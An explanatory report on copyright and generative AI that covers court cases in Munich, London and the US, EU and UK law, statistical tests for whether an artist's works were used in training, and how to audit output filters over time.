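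The publisher's own example probably fails this test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes a user asking Gemini to summarise an article which reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Gemini's answer gave the dimensions of a special pool and described critics' objections, none of which were in the article. An inaccurate summary can harm a publisher, but these invented details were not copied from its prose.

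Output controls directly affect a provider's liability under Szpunar's approach. He would hold the provider responsible if infringing uses were inherent in its business model, or if the provider had not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Cornelißen, noting that Szpunar does not specify the measures, suggests instructions not to quote, limits on the length of copied passages, and a comparison of the answer with the original.

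Comparing an answer with its sources should be easier than ordinary output filtering, because a retrieval service already has the few pages it just fetched. Close paraphrase, which Szpunar's test can cover, would still be difficult to judge.

Under his approach, publishers also have a reason to use technical barriers, because a paywall or a working block on bots should count as an effective measure against access, while a line in robots.txt may not. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training, but Cornelißen points out that it does not cover retrieval. A chatbot could therefore still describe the illustrator's latest picture even if she sent that signal.

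Google argued that publishers who make articles freely available implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. Rijo reports that Advocate General Szpunar rejected this argument. In a 19 November opinion on a Belgian law, Szpunar added that an online service's reuse of an article already on the web is a separate act within the publisher's exclusive right. He thinks publishers must remain able to refuse such use or allow it free of charge, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

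A right to refuse is of little use to a publisher if exercising it would seriously harm its business. Google's robots.txt label, Google-Extended, lets websites refuse to have their pages used to train Gemini or retrieved in the Gemini app, but it does not control the AI summaries in Google's search engine. The European Commission opened a competition investigation into those summaries in December 2025, partly out of concern that publishers might be unable to refuse without losing their place in Google's search results.

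The Commission also issued a questionnaire in 2026 on Google's search opt-out. If a website that opts out of AI summaries also loses ordinary search traffic, few publishers will opt out, however well the control works. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain, which no competition authority has found.

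The illustrator is not a press publisher, so the right in Like Company's case does not cover her website. She would have to rely on ordinary copyright in her pictures. Szpunar's reasoning may help her by analogy, especially if a service fetches her birthday card and returns something close enough to replace it. But if the service only uses her pale washes in a different picture, it is taking her style, which copyright generally does not protect.

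### When the model itself may be a copy

An output filter is a much better defence if a model contains no copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether models contain such copies, though on different evidence.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in answers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* says the text and data mining exception did not excuse either infringement.

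If the ruling in *GEMA v OpenAI* stands, a filter that hides song lyrics prevents infringement in the output but not in the model itself. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require filters together with licences or retraining. The developer of an open-weight model would have a bigger problem, since every download might count as another copy of the lyrics.

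OpenAI appealed the ruling in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Regional Court expected the Like Company case to clarify the relevant EU law. But if the Court of Justice follows Szpunar's advice and leaves the training questions unanswered, the Munich judges may have to decide without that guidance or refer their own questions.

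In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" under UK law because Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the model's weights in the UK. Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs. The judge, Smith (2025), rejected Getty's argument in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, holding that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

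The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the facts differed. In the Munich case, users could get the lyrics back out of the model, while the parties in London agreed that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs. A UK court could still rule differently on a model shown to have memorised a picture. The Munich reasoning might help the illustrator if the March model could reproduce her bridge cover. It would do little to protect her style, because a general ability to draw loose outlines is not a copy of any one work.

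Prompt blocking also affected which claims the London court heard. Getty had claimed that some of Stable Diffusion's pictures infringed its copyright. Stability then blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples. Smith recorded that Getty dropped the claim because the block had substantially achieved what Getty wanted from the court. Mishcon de Reya points out that another rights holder might have a stronger reason to pursue such a claim.

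This was a narrow practical success for a prompt filter. Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI* describes filters against the specific prompts at issue, so other wording might still have got past them. The filters could not control copies that people had already downloaded, and Smith accepted that UK downloads might have reached the millions.

The court also did not rule that blocking prompts is an adequate legal response. In a later ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) dismissed the abandoned claims and ordered that the circumstances be noted, so that nobody could suggest the court had ruled on them. Getty's lawyers had written that the oral evidence at trial influenced their decision to drop the claims. Stability therefore could not cite the case as proof that a filter defeats an infringement claim.

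Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", calling the question novel and important. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. A win for Getty would mainly affect downloadable models. Smith found that downloading Stable Diffusion brings a copy into the UK, but using Stability's hosted service does not, because its servers are abroad. Taylor Wessing (2026) therefore expects that Stability could avoid this kind of liability by offering only the hosted version.

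That would push developers towards services where they can keep filters in place. But a model hosted abroad would escape this claim even if Stability removed every filter, so the filters would not be what made the service lawful.

### Output safeguards and fair use in the United States

US law has no equivalent of Article 4. Developers usually rely on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. The illustrator's opt-out notice does not determine the outcome, but output safeguards can affect it.

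In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training the language model Claude on books was fair use. Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users, and the authors who sued did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Alsup compared these filters with Google's limits on how much of a book people could see in its book search. He wrote that the case would have been different if users had received infringing text.

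The filters did not excuse how Anthropic obtained some of the books. Alsup held that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. EU law would also distinguish the source of the copies from what users receive, since a European opt-out concerns the copying, but the result would differ.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Experts could not get Meta's Llama models to produce more than about 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Meta had trained the models to resist this. Because people can download Llama, a safeguard in the weights was more relevant than a filter on Meta's servers would have been.

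Chhabria was much more concerned than Alsup about competition from new works. He reasoned that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with books that copied none of their sentences, and that training would often be unlawful for this reason. Meta won because the plaintiffs had not offered enough evidence of this harm. A filter that catches copied passages would not reduce this kind of competition.

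This argument could matter more to the illustrator than the rules on copying. If the March model filled online shops with picture books that resembled hers, she could point to lost sales without showing that anyone had copied the bridge cover. A control that actually suppressed her style might then help the company's defence, even though copyright law does not require the company to suppress styles. No judge in these two cases had to decide that point.

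The U.S. Copyright Office takes a similar view of safeguards in its 2025 report on training. It says the amount copied may count less against a developer if effective limits prevent the model from producing protected material. The Office objects to requiring owners to opt out, because that reverses the basic rule that others need their consent. The Office's views can influence judges but do not bind them.

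A developer can lose a copyright case even if its tool's outputs do not show the copied material. Ross Intelligence trained its legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), the trial judge accepted that the tool's answers did not show users Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points, and counted this in Ross's favour when considering the amount copied. Ross still lost, mainly because it had used the headnotes to build a competing product.

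On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) report. Ross's tool found existing court decisions and did not generate new text, so the case is not a direct guide to image generators. Still, the ruling makes it risky for developers to assume that hiding protected works from users settles whether training on them is lawful.

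Rights holders can also obtain output controls while the dispute about training continues. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued over Claude's use of song lyrics. The parties agreed on output "guardrails", and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. Anthropic had to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. If the publishers found that the guardrails had failed, they could notify Anthropic, which had to investigate and respond. Either side could ask the court to settle a disagreement.

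The agreement did not settle whether training on the lyrics was lawful. In March 2025, Lee refused the publishers' separate request for a preliminary order against using the lyrics for training. For an artist worried that a company might quietly switch off its filter, the agreement is a better model than a voluntary policy because a court can enforce it. But it protects lyrics, where copying is relatively easy to recognise. An agreement to suppress a style would need a way to decide when the company had broken it.

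### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK has no general opt-out system for commercial training. Its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies the illustrator's pictures in the UK to train a commercial model normally needs her permission, whether or not she has posted a notice.

Bristows' account of the Getty case is out of date in describing the government's plan for a commercial exception with an opt-out as part of an ongoing consultation. In its March 2026 report, the government said that this was no longer its preferred option. It did not rule the exception out permanently, but for now the existing law applies.

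In October 2025, Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception. The government began considering licensing instead, including whether to create a paid collective scheme. Australia also has no broad fair use defence like the American one, so a developer there would find it harder to use output filters to justify training without permission.

These rules protect artists less well when a company trains its model abroad. Getty had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK. An illustrator in London or Sydney could face the same problem with the March model. Even if her own country's law gave her a strong right to refuse training, the only infringement she could challenge at home might be a picture the model delivered there.

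## Checking whether a work was used in training

Suppose the company releases a new model the following spring and says it trained on no opted-out works. The illustrator could test the model for traces of her pictures, or look for them in records of what the company collected. The tests work much better on a large portfolio than on one picture, and critics doubt that most of them can prove a work was used. Records can be conclusive, but the ones companies must publish describe websites and datasets, not individual pictures.

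### Testing a single picture

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given work was in a model's training data. It relies on a model's tendency to do slightly better on examples it trained on. For the bridge cover and a diffusion model, the simplest version works like this:

1. The tester adds a known amount of random noise to the cover.
2. The model predicts that noise, and the tester measures how far off the prediction is.
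3. The tester does the same with pictures that were definitely not in the training data.
4. The tester sets a threshold, such as the error that only 1% of those outside pictures fall below. If the cover's error is lower still, the test counts it as a training picture.

The error in step 2 is the same one that training reduces:

error = ‖*ε* − *f*(*x*, *t*)‖²

Here *ε* is the noise the tester added, *x* is the noisy picture, *t* is the amount of noise, and *f*(*x*, *t*) is the model's prediction.

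One picture gives a weak signal because its content usually affects the model's error more than whether the model trained on it does. A model can predict a pale wash more accurately than a crowded market scene even if it trained only on the market scene. In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) tried four such tests on eight diffusion models. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of pictures outside the training data, the tests caught an average of 1.0% to 2.2% of the training pictures, compared with 1% for random guessing. The best result on any one model was 5.6%.

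Many earlier studies reported much higher accuracy because they tested models fine-tuned on small sets of pictures, as Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*. Fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace of each picture than the original training does.

### Pooling a portfolio

Dataset inference looks for the same weak signal across many works at once. The version in *CDI*, short for Copyrighted Data Identification, compares an artist's published pictures with an equal number of unpublished ones:

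1. The tester runs both groups through the model and records several measurements for each picture, including its prediction error at ten noise levels.
2. Using part of each group, the tester trains a simple scoring formula to tell published pictures from unpublished ones.
3. The tester applies the formula to the remaining pictures, and rotates the parts until every picture has a score.
4. A statistical test checks whether the published pictures score higher on average. The result counts as positive if chance would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time.

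Pooling works because random differences between pictures tend to cancel out. Suppose training raises a picture's score by 0.1, while scores typically vary by 1 from picture to picture. With 100 pictures in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the averages by about 0.14, which is enough to hide the effect. With 2,000, that shift falls to about 0.03, so the effect becomes detectable.

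Dubiński and colleagues needed as few as 70 published pictures to detect training data in one model trained on 80,000 images, and 2,000 in a high-resolution model trained on about 1.3 million. With 1,000 published pictures and a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected the training data at least 93% of the time on five of the eight models, but only 25% of the time on the worst. The test could still work when more than half of the published pictures had not been in the training data. When none of them had, the average p-value was about 0.4, far above the 0.01 threshold for a positive result.

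These results are better than any from a single picture, but the illustrator would struggle to repeat them. She has several hundred published pictures and would need as many unpublished ones of the same kind. The test also requires more of an artist's pictures when the training set is larger, and the March model was trained on many millions of pictures. The tester also needs the model's noise predictions, which image services don't normally provide. The researchers therefore intended the test for a trusted third party in a legal dispute, although anyone could run it on an open-weight model.

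### Newer tests

Qi and colleagues designed a test that needs only the pictures a hosted model returns. They take a caption for the picture being checked and have a language model rewrite it, changing the wording, the writing style or some of the content. They generate ten pictures from each version, compare them with the original, and keep the closest matches. If the original was in the training data, small changes to the caption should still produce pictures that resemble it.

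The signal was again weak for single pictures. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test identified 14% to 18% of training pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, including 3.5. It did much better with sets of 30 pictures. Given one set from the training data and one from outside, it ranked them correctly more than 95% of the time. That figure doesn't give the false-positive rate at any particular threshold, which an accused company would want to know.

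The test also beat earlier methods on DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. But OpenAI and Google have not published those models' training data, so the researchers had to assume which pictures were in it. They treated pictures from a LAION dataset as used in training and Flickr photographs from after 1 January 2025 as not used. They filtered the two groups to make them similar, but some of the LAION pictures may not have been in the training data. Both companies have since released newer models.

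*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need unpublished works. It uses a different type of image generator to make an altered version of each suspect picture, which serves as the example from outside the training data. It also passes the originals through part of that generator so that both groups carry the same digital traces, then estimates what share of the originals was in the training data.

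Averages give the basic idea. If training pictures score 0.8, outside pictures 0.4 and the artist's pictures 0.5, then:

0.5 = share × 0.8 + (1 − share) × 0.4

The share is 25%. The real method compares whole distributions of scores. On one model, its estimates were off by an average of about six percentage points, and testing 1,000 pictures took 42.5 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. All the models had been trained on ImageNet, a standard research collection. The researchers left out the case in which none of the pictures had been used, where an artist might falsely accuse a company. They leave that case to dataset inference.

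### Why a positive result may not be proof

Suppose 10,000 artists whose work was not used in training each run a test with a 1% false-positive rate. About 100 will get a positive result and seem to have strong evidence against the company. Suppose another 1,000 artists whose work was used also run the test, and it detects 25% of these cases. That adds 250 correct positive results. If everyone with a positive result accuses the company, about 29% of the accusations will be false.

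*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends judging tests at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. A rate of 0.1% would reduce the 100 false accusations to ten. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that can be added to existing tests to limit the expected share of accusations that are false.

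All these sums assume that someone can measure the false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that for a large commercial model nobody outside can. To measure it, the illustrator would need to know how the same model would behave if it had trained without her pictures. She doesn't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford to retrain the model anyway. She has to use a comparison set instead, and the obvious choices have problems:

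- Pictures made after the model's training ended may differ in subject or technique, so the model may find them harder for reasons unrelated to training.
- Unpublished drafts are usually rougher than finished work.
- Even if she had chosen at random which of two finished drawings to publish, publication would have changed what else is on the web.

The last problem, that a model can learn about a work without training on it, is the hardest to fix. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained without any of the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the name also appears in reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan writing. In the same way, a model might do better on the illustrator's published badger than on an unpublished hedgehog because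 it trained on fan art of the badger.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag items that merely resemble a training example. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) ran 335 checks on language models using three methods, and only 201 gave the right answer. Dataset inference produced false positives when the comparison set differed from the suspect set. The paper concluded that open records are still the most reliable evidence.

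The objection is convincing against anyone who presents a test alone as proof. A positive result could still be useful if it helped persuade a judge to let the illustrator's lawyers inspect the company's data.

### Planting marks before publication

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept one kind of membership test, in which the artist creates the comparison set by chance before publishing anything:

1. The illustrator prepares 1,000 different faint marks and draws one at random. She adds it to her new pictures and keeps the other 999 private.
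2. Once the model is out, she measures how strongly it responds to each of the 1,000 marks.
3. She counts the result as positive if the mark she used ranks among the top ten.

If the model didn't train on her marked pictures, her random draw can't have affected it, so the mark she used is no more likely to rank highly than any other. With *k* winning places and *N* marks, this gives:

false-positive rate ≤ *k* ÷ *N* = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

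She can calculate this without knowing anything about the training data. But the mark must be something nobody would imitate, or the model could learn it from other people's pictures.

Similar methods exist for text. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), an author publishes one watermarked rewording of each document and keeps others private for comparison. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) uses a secret, random choice of word pairs and checks whether a model's writing favours them.

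For pictures, Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, blend a hidden image into every picture in a collection. They change mainly the broad patterns of light and colour, which image models learn readily:

new pattern = old pattern + 0.02 × *M* × (hidden pattern − old pattern)

*M* is 1 for the broadest patterns and falls towards 0 for fine detail, so the change is hard to see. A small classifier then checks pictures from the suspect model for the hidden pattern.

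The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 on marked pictures. Across eight settings, the classifier detected on average 91.1% of the pictures these models produced, at a 1% false-positive rate. Judging each model from 30 pictures gave the right answer 94.8% of the time on average, but only 58.5% in the hardest setting, where the training pictures had been altered. The attacks that removed the mark most effectively also badly damaged image quality.

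This method doesn't provide the exact guarantee, because Ho and colleagues estimate false positives from models trained on unmarked pictures rather than from a random draw. They also marked every picture in the fine-tuning set by default. A few hundred marked pictures among many millions would leave a much fainter trace. The method therefore looks better suited to catching a fan who trains an adapter on the illustrator's portfolio.

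A developer could also try to clean planted marks out of the data before training. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) presents a tool that weakens the marks while keeping the data useful. Like cloaking, marking comes too late for pictures that are already online.

### When a filter hides the evidence

If a model reproduces the bridge cover almost exactly, the illustrator hardly needs statistics to show that the cover was used in training. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept such a copy as sound evidence when it is too long or detailed to arise by chance. GEMA relied on this kind of evidence when it showed that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics.

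An output filter that blocks near-copies also blocks this evidence. If the illustrator asks a hosted service for her cover and is refused, she usually can't tell which filter acted or whether the model had memorised the cover. Prompt rewriting could also interfere with the test by Qi and colleagues, because it depends on the exact wording of each caption. *SoK* (2024), a review of methods for auditing the use of copyrighted data, lists deliberate changes to a model's output as one way to defeat an audit.

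The filter makes the company's use of an artist's work harder to prove, even if the company installed it only to prevent infringement. She would need the company's cooperation or a legal order to test a hosted model without its filters.

### Looking in the records

Records avoid the statistical problems, but they differ greatly in detail.

| Record | What it contains | Could the illustrator find her bridge cover? |
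|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content | No, though she might find her publisher's domain |
| California disclosure | A general description of the datasets | No |
| Open dataset | A link and caption for each picture, in LAION's case | Yes, if she knows which dataset to search |
| Inspection in a lawsuit | The training data, or the part made available | Yes, through her lawyers or their experts |
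| AI Office investigation | Company documents and access to the model | Probably not |

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this should help copyright holders, among others, exercise their rights. For scraped content, providers using the Commission's template list the top 10% of domains by volume, or fewer if they are small companies. A personal website with a few hundred pictures is unlikely to make that list. Even if it did, the summary would not identify which pictures the provider had kept.

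Some providers have not published a public summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries as of 7 August 2026 and judged that 20 more models should have had one. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

California's disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post a high-level summary that covers the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate amount of data, and whether any of it is copyrighted. A statement that a model was trained on copyrighted pictures wouldn't help an illustrator show that any of them were hers.

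Inspecting the training data in a lawsuit can answer her question directly. An expert could compute a fingerprint of the bridge cover and search the data for matches, including copies from the publisher's site or the parent's blog. In a case brought by authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let their lawyers examine training data on a secured computer without internet access. In the *New York Times* case, the publishers' team spent more than 150 hours searching the data, then told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the search results. Few illustrators could pay for such a search on their own.

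A lawsuit can also produce a list that everyone affected can search. Authors covered by Anthropic's settlement over pirated books could look up their work among roughly 480,000 titles, but the list didn't show which books the company had used for training.

In the EU, a regulator can now investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the AI Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not change these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

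The illustrator can complain to the office herself. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that anyone may file a complaint about a suspected breach. The office could then ask how the company's crawler handled opt-outs, or examine the model without its filters. But under a recital of the AI Act, the office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance, so she may never get an answer about the bridge cover. The office may also lack the staff for many such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

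## Checking whether an output control works and stays on

An output control is easier to test than a claim about training data because anyone with an account can ask the service for pictures. But an illustrator who types her own name ten times and gets ten refusals learns very little. The filter may still miss descriptions of her style, work only on the website, or disappear with the next update. An artists' association or a regulator could learn much more from a planned audit.

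### Designing the audit

For one artist, the audit could work like this:

1. The association writes 900 prompts before it tests anything. Of these, 300 name the illustrator, 300 describe her style without naming her, and 300 supply one of her pictures and ask for a new one like it. The association also defines what will count as a failure.
2. It writes matching prompts for a comparison group of illustrators who haven't opted out. Some draw in a similar way, and some are about as well known as she is.
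3. It sends the prompts from ordinary accounts, through the website, the app and the developer interface, and records every refusal.
4. Human judges compare each picture with real works by several artists and say whose style it matches, if anyone's. They don't see the prompt. Software gives the same pictures a style similarity score.
5. The association repeats the test after each model update and on a few unannounced dates in between.

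A test that used only names would make most filters look more effective than they are, since services refuse names far more often than descriptions. The wording of a description also matters. Hoag and colleagues found that Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones. They used a language model to write the descriptions and warn that filters built on language models may have caught more of them as a result, so people should write at least some of the test prompts. The illustrator also has to agree to the reference-picture test, because it sends her work to the company.

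If the association fixes the prompts in advance, it can't pick only those that support its case, and it can compare results from one round to the next. But a company that knows the prompts could block just those, as Stability did with the prompts behind Getty's examples, so the association should keep some of them secret.

The comparison group helps explain why the service never produces the illustrator's style. A control may be working, or the model may never have learned her style. If the service does produce the styles of equally obscure illustrators when given their names, a control becomes the more likely explanation, although the company might also have left her work out of training. The group can also reveal a filter that protects her by refusing requests for anyone who draws with loose ink outlines.

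Human judges are necessary because automated measures of style give conflicting results. The judges should work blind, since a judge who knows that a prompt named the illustrator will look for features of that illustrator's style, such as animals with small feet. Hoag and colleagues withheld the prompt even from their software judge to avoid biasing it. The style scores are still useful for comparing rounds, because if the human verdicts change but the scores don't, the new panel of judges may be the reason.

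Judges will also make mistakes. If they credit the illustrator with 4% of the pictures made from unrelated prompts, the same rate for prompts that name her is no evidence of imitation.

Finally, the association has to decide how to treat retries. Urman and colleagues sent each refused prompt up to five times before recording it as blocked, which measures what a persistent user can get. An audit should report that result alongside the result for first attempts only, which measures what a casual user gets.

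### What a clean result means

Suppose none of the 300 prompts that name the illustrator produces an imitation. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The association can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The exact limit comes from solving this equation for *p*:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

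For any large number of clean trials *n*, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

If users make a million requests for imitations a day, a 1% failure rate allows up to 10,000 imitations a day. To lower this upper bound to 100 a day, testers would need about 30,000 trials with no failures. Users can also retry. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who makes fifty attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

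Most audits will find a few failures, so the association needs a rule for those as well. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) offers one that would also suit this purpose. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance and calculates a range for the true rate. The system passes if the whole range is within the tolerance and fails if the whole range is above it. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive. With a tolerance of 2%, and 95% confidence in each end of the range, 300 trials would give these results:

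| Failures in 300 trials | Range for the true failure rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 1.0% | Pass |
| 3 | 0.3% to 2.6% | Inconclusive |
| 12 | 2.3% to 6.4% | Fail |

The association would need more trials to resolve an inconclusive result, including one from comparing two versions of a model. If failures rise from three to nine after an update, the increase could still be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the association would need roughly 800 trials of each version.

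These figures hold only for prompts like those tested. If the 300 prompts are in English and spell the illustrator's name correctly, the results give no limit for misspellings or for requests in Korean.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running 30 prompts ten times each produces 300 pictures but less information than 300 different prompts would, because a filter that stops a prompt once will probably stop it again. A standard correction for this is:

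effective number of trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and *r* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.3, the 300 pictures count as only 81 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to just under 4%.

### What testing from outside cannot show

A refusal doesn't show which control caused it. The services that Hoag and colleagues tested generally returned only an error code for filtered content. The cause could have been a list of blocked names, a classifier applied to the prompt, or a check on a finished picture that the user never saw. Google's Nano Banana had no code for filtered content, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals. They could not strictly prove that any refusal concerned intellectual property, since a violent prompt might trigger the same code.

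The illustrator needs to know which control acted, because a list of names won't help when someone uploads her bridge cover. Hoag and colleagues say that measuring a guardrail's effect would take an experiment that switches it on and off. The provider can run that experiment, but a customer can't.

Testers also cannot confirm that every customer gets the same control. Hoag and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to have similar refusal rates, which suggests shared filters, but they tested only developer interfaces. A company might use looser settings for a large advertising agency whose account auditors cannot access.

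Testing also can't show that a control will stay on. Hoag and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot from March 2026 and warn that the guardrails may have changed since. Even with monthly audits, the company could switch off a filter the day after each one, so some audits should be unannounced.

### Getting evidence from inside the service

To fill these gaps, the association needs information that only the provider has. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty ways of monitoring and controlling deployed AI, based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The table uses those ratings for the two kinds of technical proof.

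| Remedy | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of rewritten prompts | Whether the service removed or replaced the artist's name | Available from some services, through developer interfaces |
| Access to logs | What real users requested and received | Logs exist, but outsiders have had to go to court for them |
| Independent audit with inside access | Which control acted, and what happens without it | Technically possible now, but dependent on the provider or a regulator |
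| Hardware proof | That a stated model or filter produced a given output | Working prototypes; roughly two to three years from use in AI services |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without trusting the hardware | Too slow for large models; roughly five to ten years away |

Disclosing rewritten prompts would be the easiest remedy. If the rewriting step replaced the illustrator's name with "soft ink and watercolour", the association could see the change. The association could then repeat Urman and colleagues' comparison of original and rewritten prompts to see how much difference it makes.

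But providers can withdraw this information at any time. Around March 2026, xAI's interface began returning an empty field where the rewritten prompt had been, so Urman and colleagues had to drop the company from their study. Disclosing the rewritten prompt also wouldn't reveal steering or output filters.

An independent auditor with inside access could send the same prompts with each control on and then off, which outsiders can't do. The auditor could also check the settings for different customers. According to Ansari, three of the four providers offered tools for evaluating models, though OpenAI had scheduled its own to close in November 2026. None of the three signs the results in a way that would reveal tampering, so a reader has to trust whoever ran the test. An audit is also more effective if the provider must act on a bad result, as Anthropic must act on a reported failure under its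 agreement with the music publishers.

### The logs in the *New York Times* case

Logs record what real users typed, so they avoid the main weakness of an audit with invented prompts. The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles.

OpenAI offered to search for the relevant conversations itself. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal and ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million chat logs, and Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

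A sample of that size could reveal far more about rare failures than any test with a few hundred prompts. If a perfect search of 20 million randomly chosen conversations found no copying, the rate would be below about 0.15 per million. But this sample covers only December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

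In March 2026, more than two years after the Times sued, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs date from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. They were anonymous and "recently discovered", according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). Comparing them with later conversations is the closest an outsider could come to switching the filter off, although users and models also changed over that period.

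In July, the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI over its handling of the evidence. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, removed so much text from the rest that they were "unusable", and concealed its ability to search its own data. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the allegations. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

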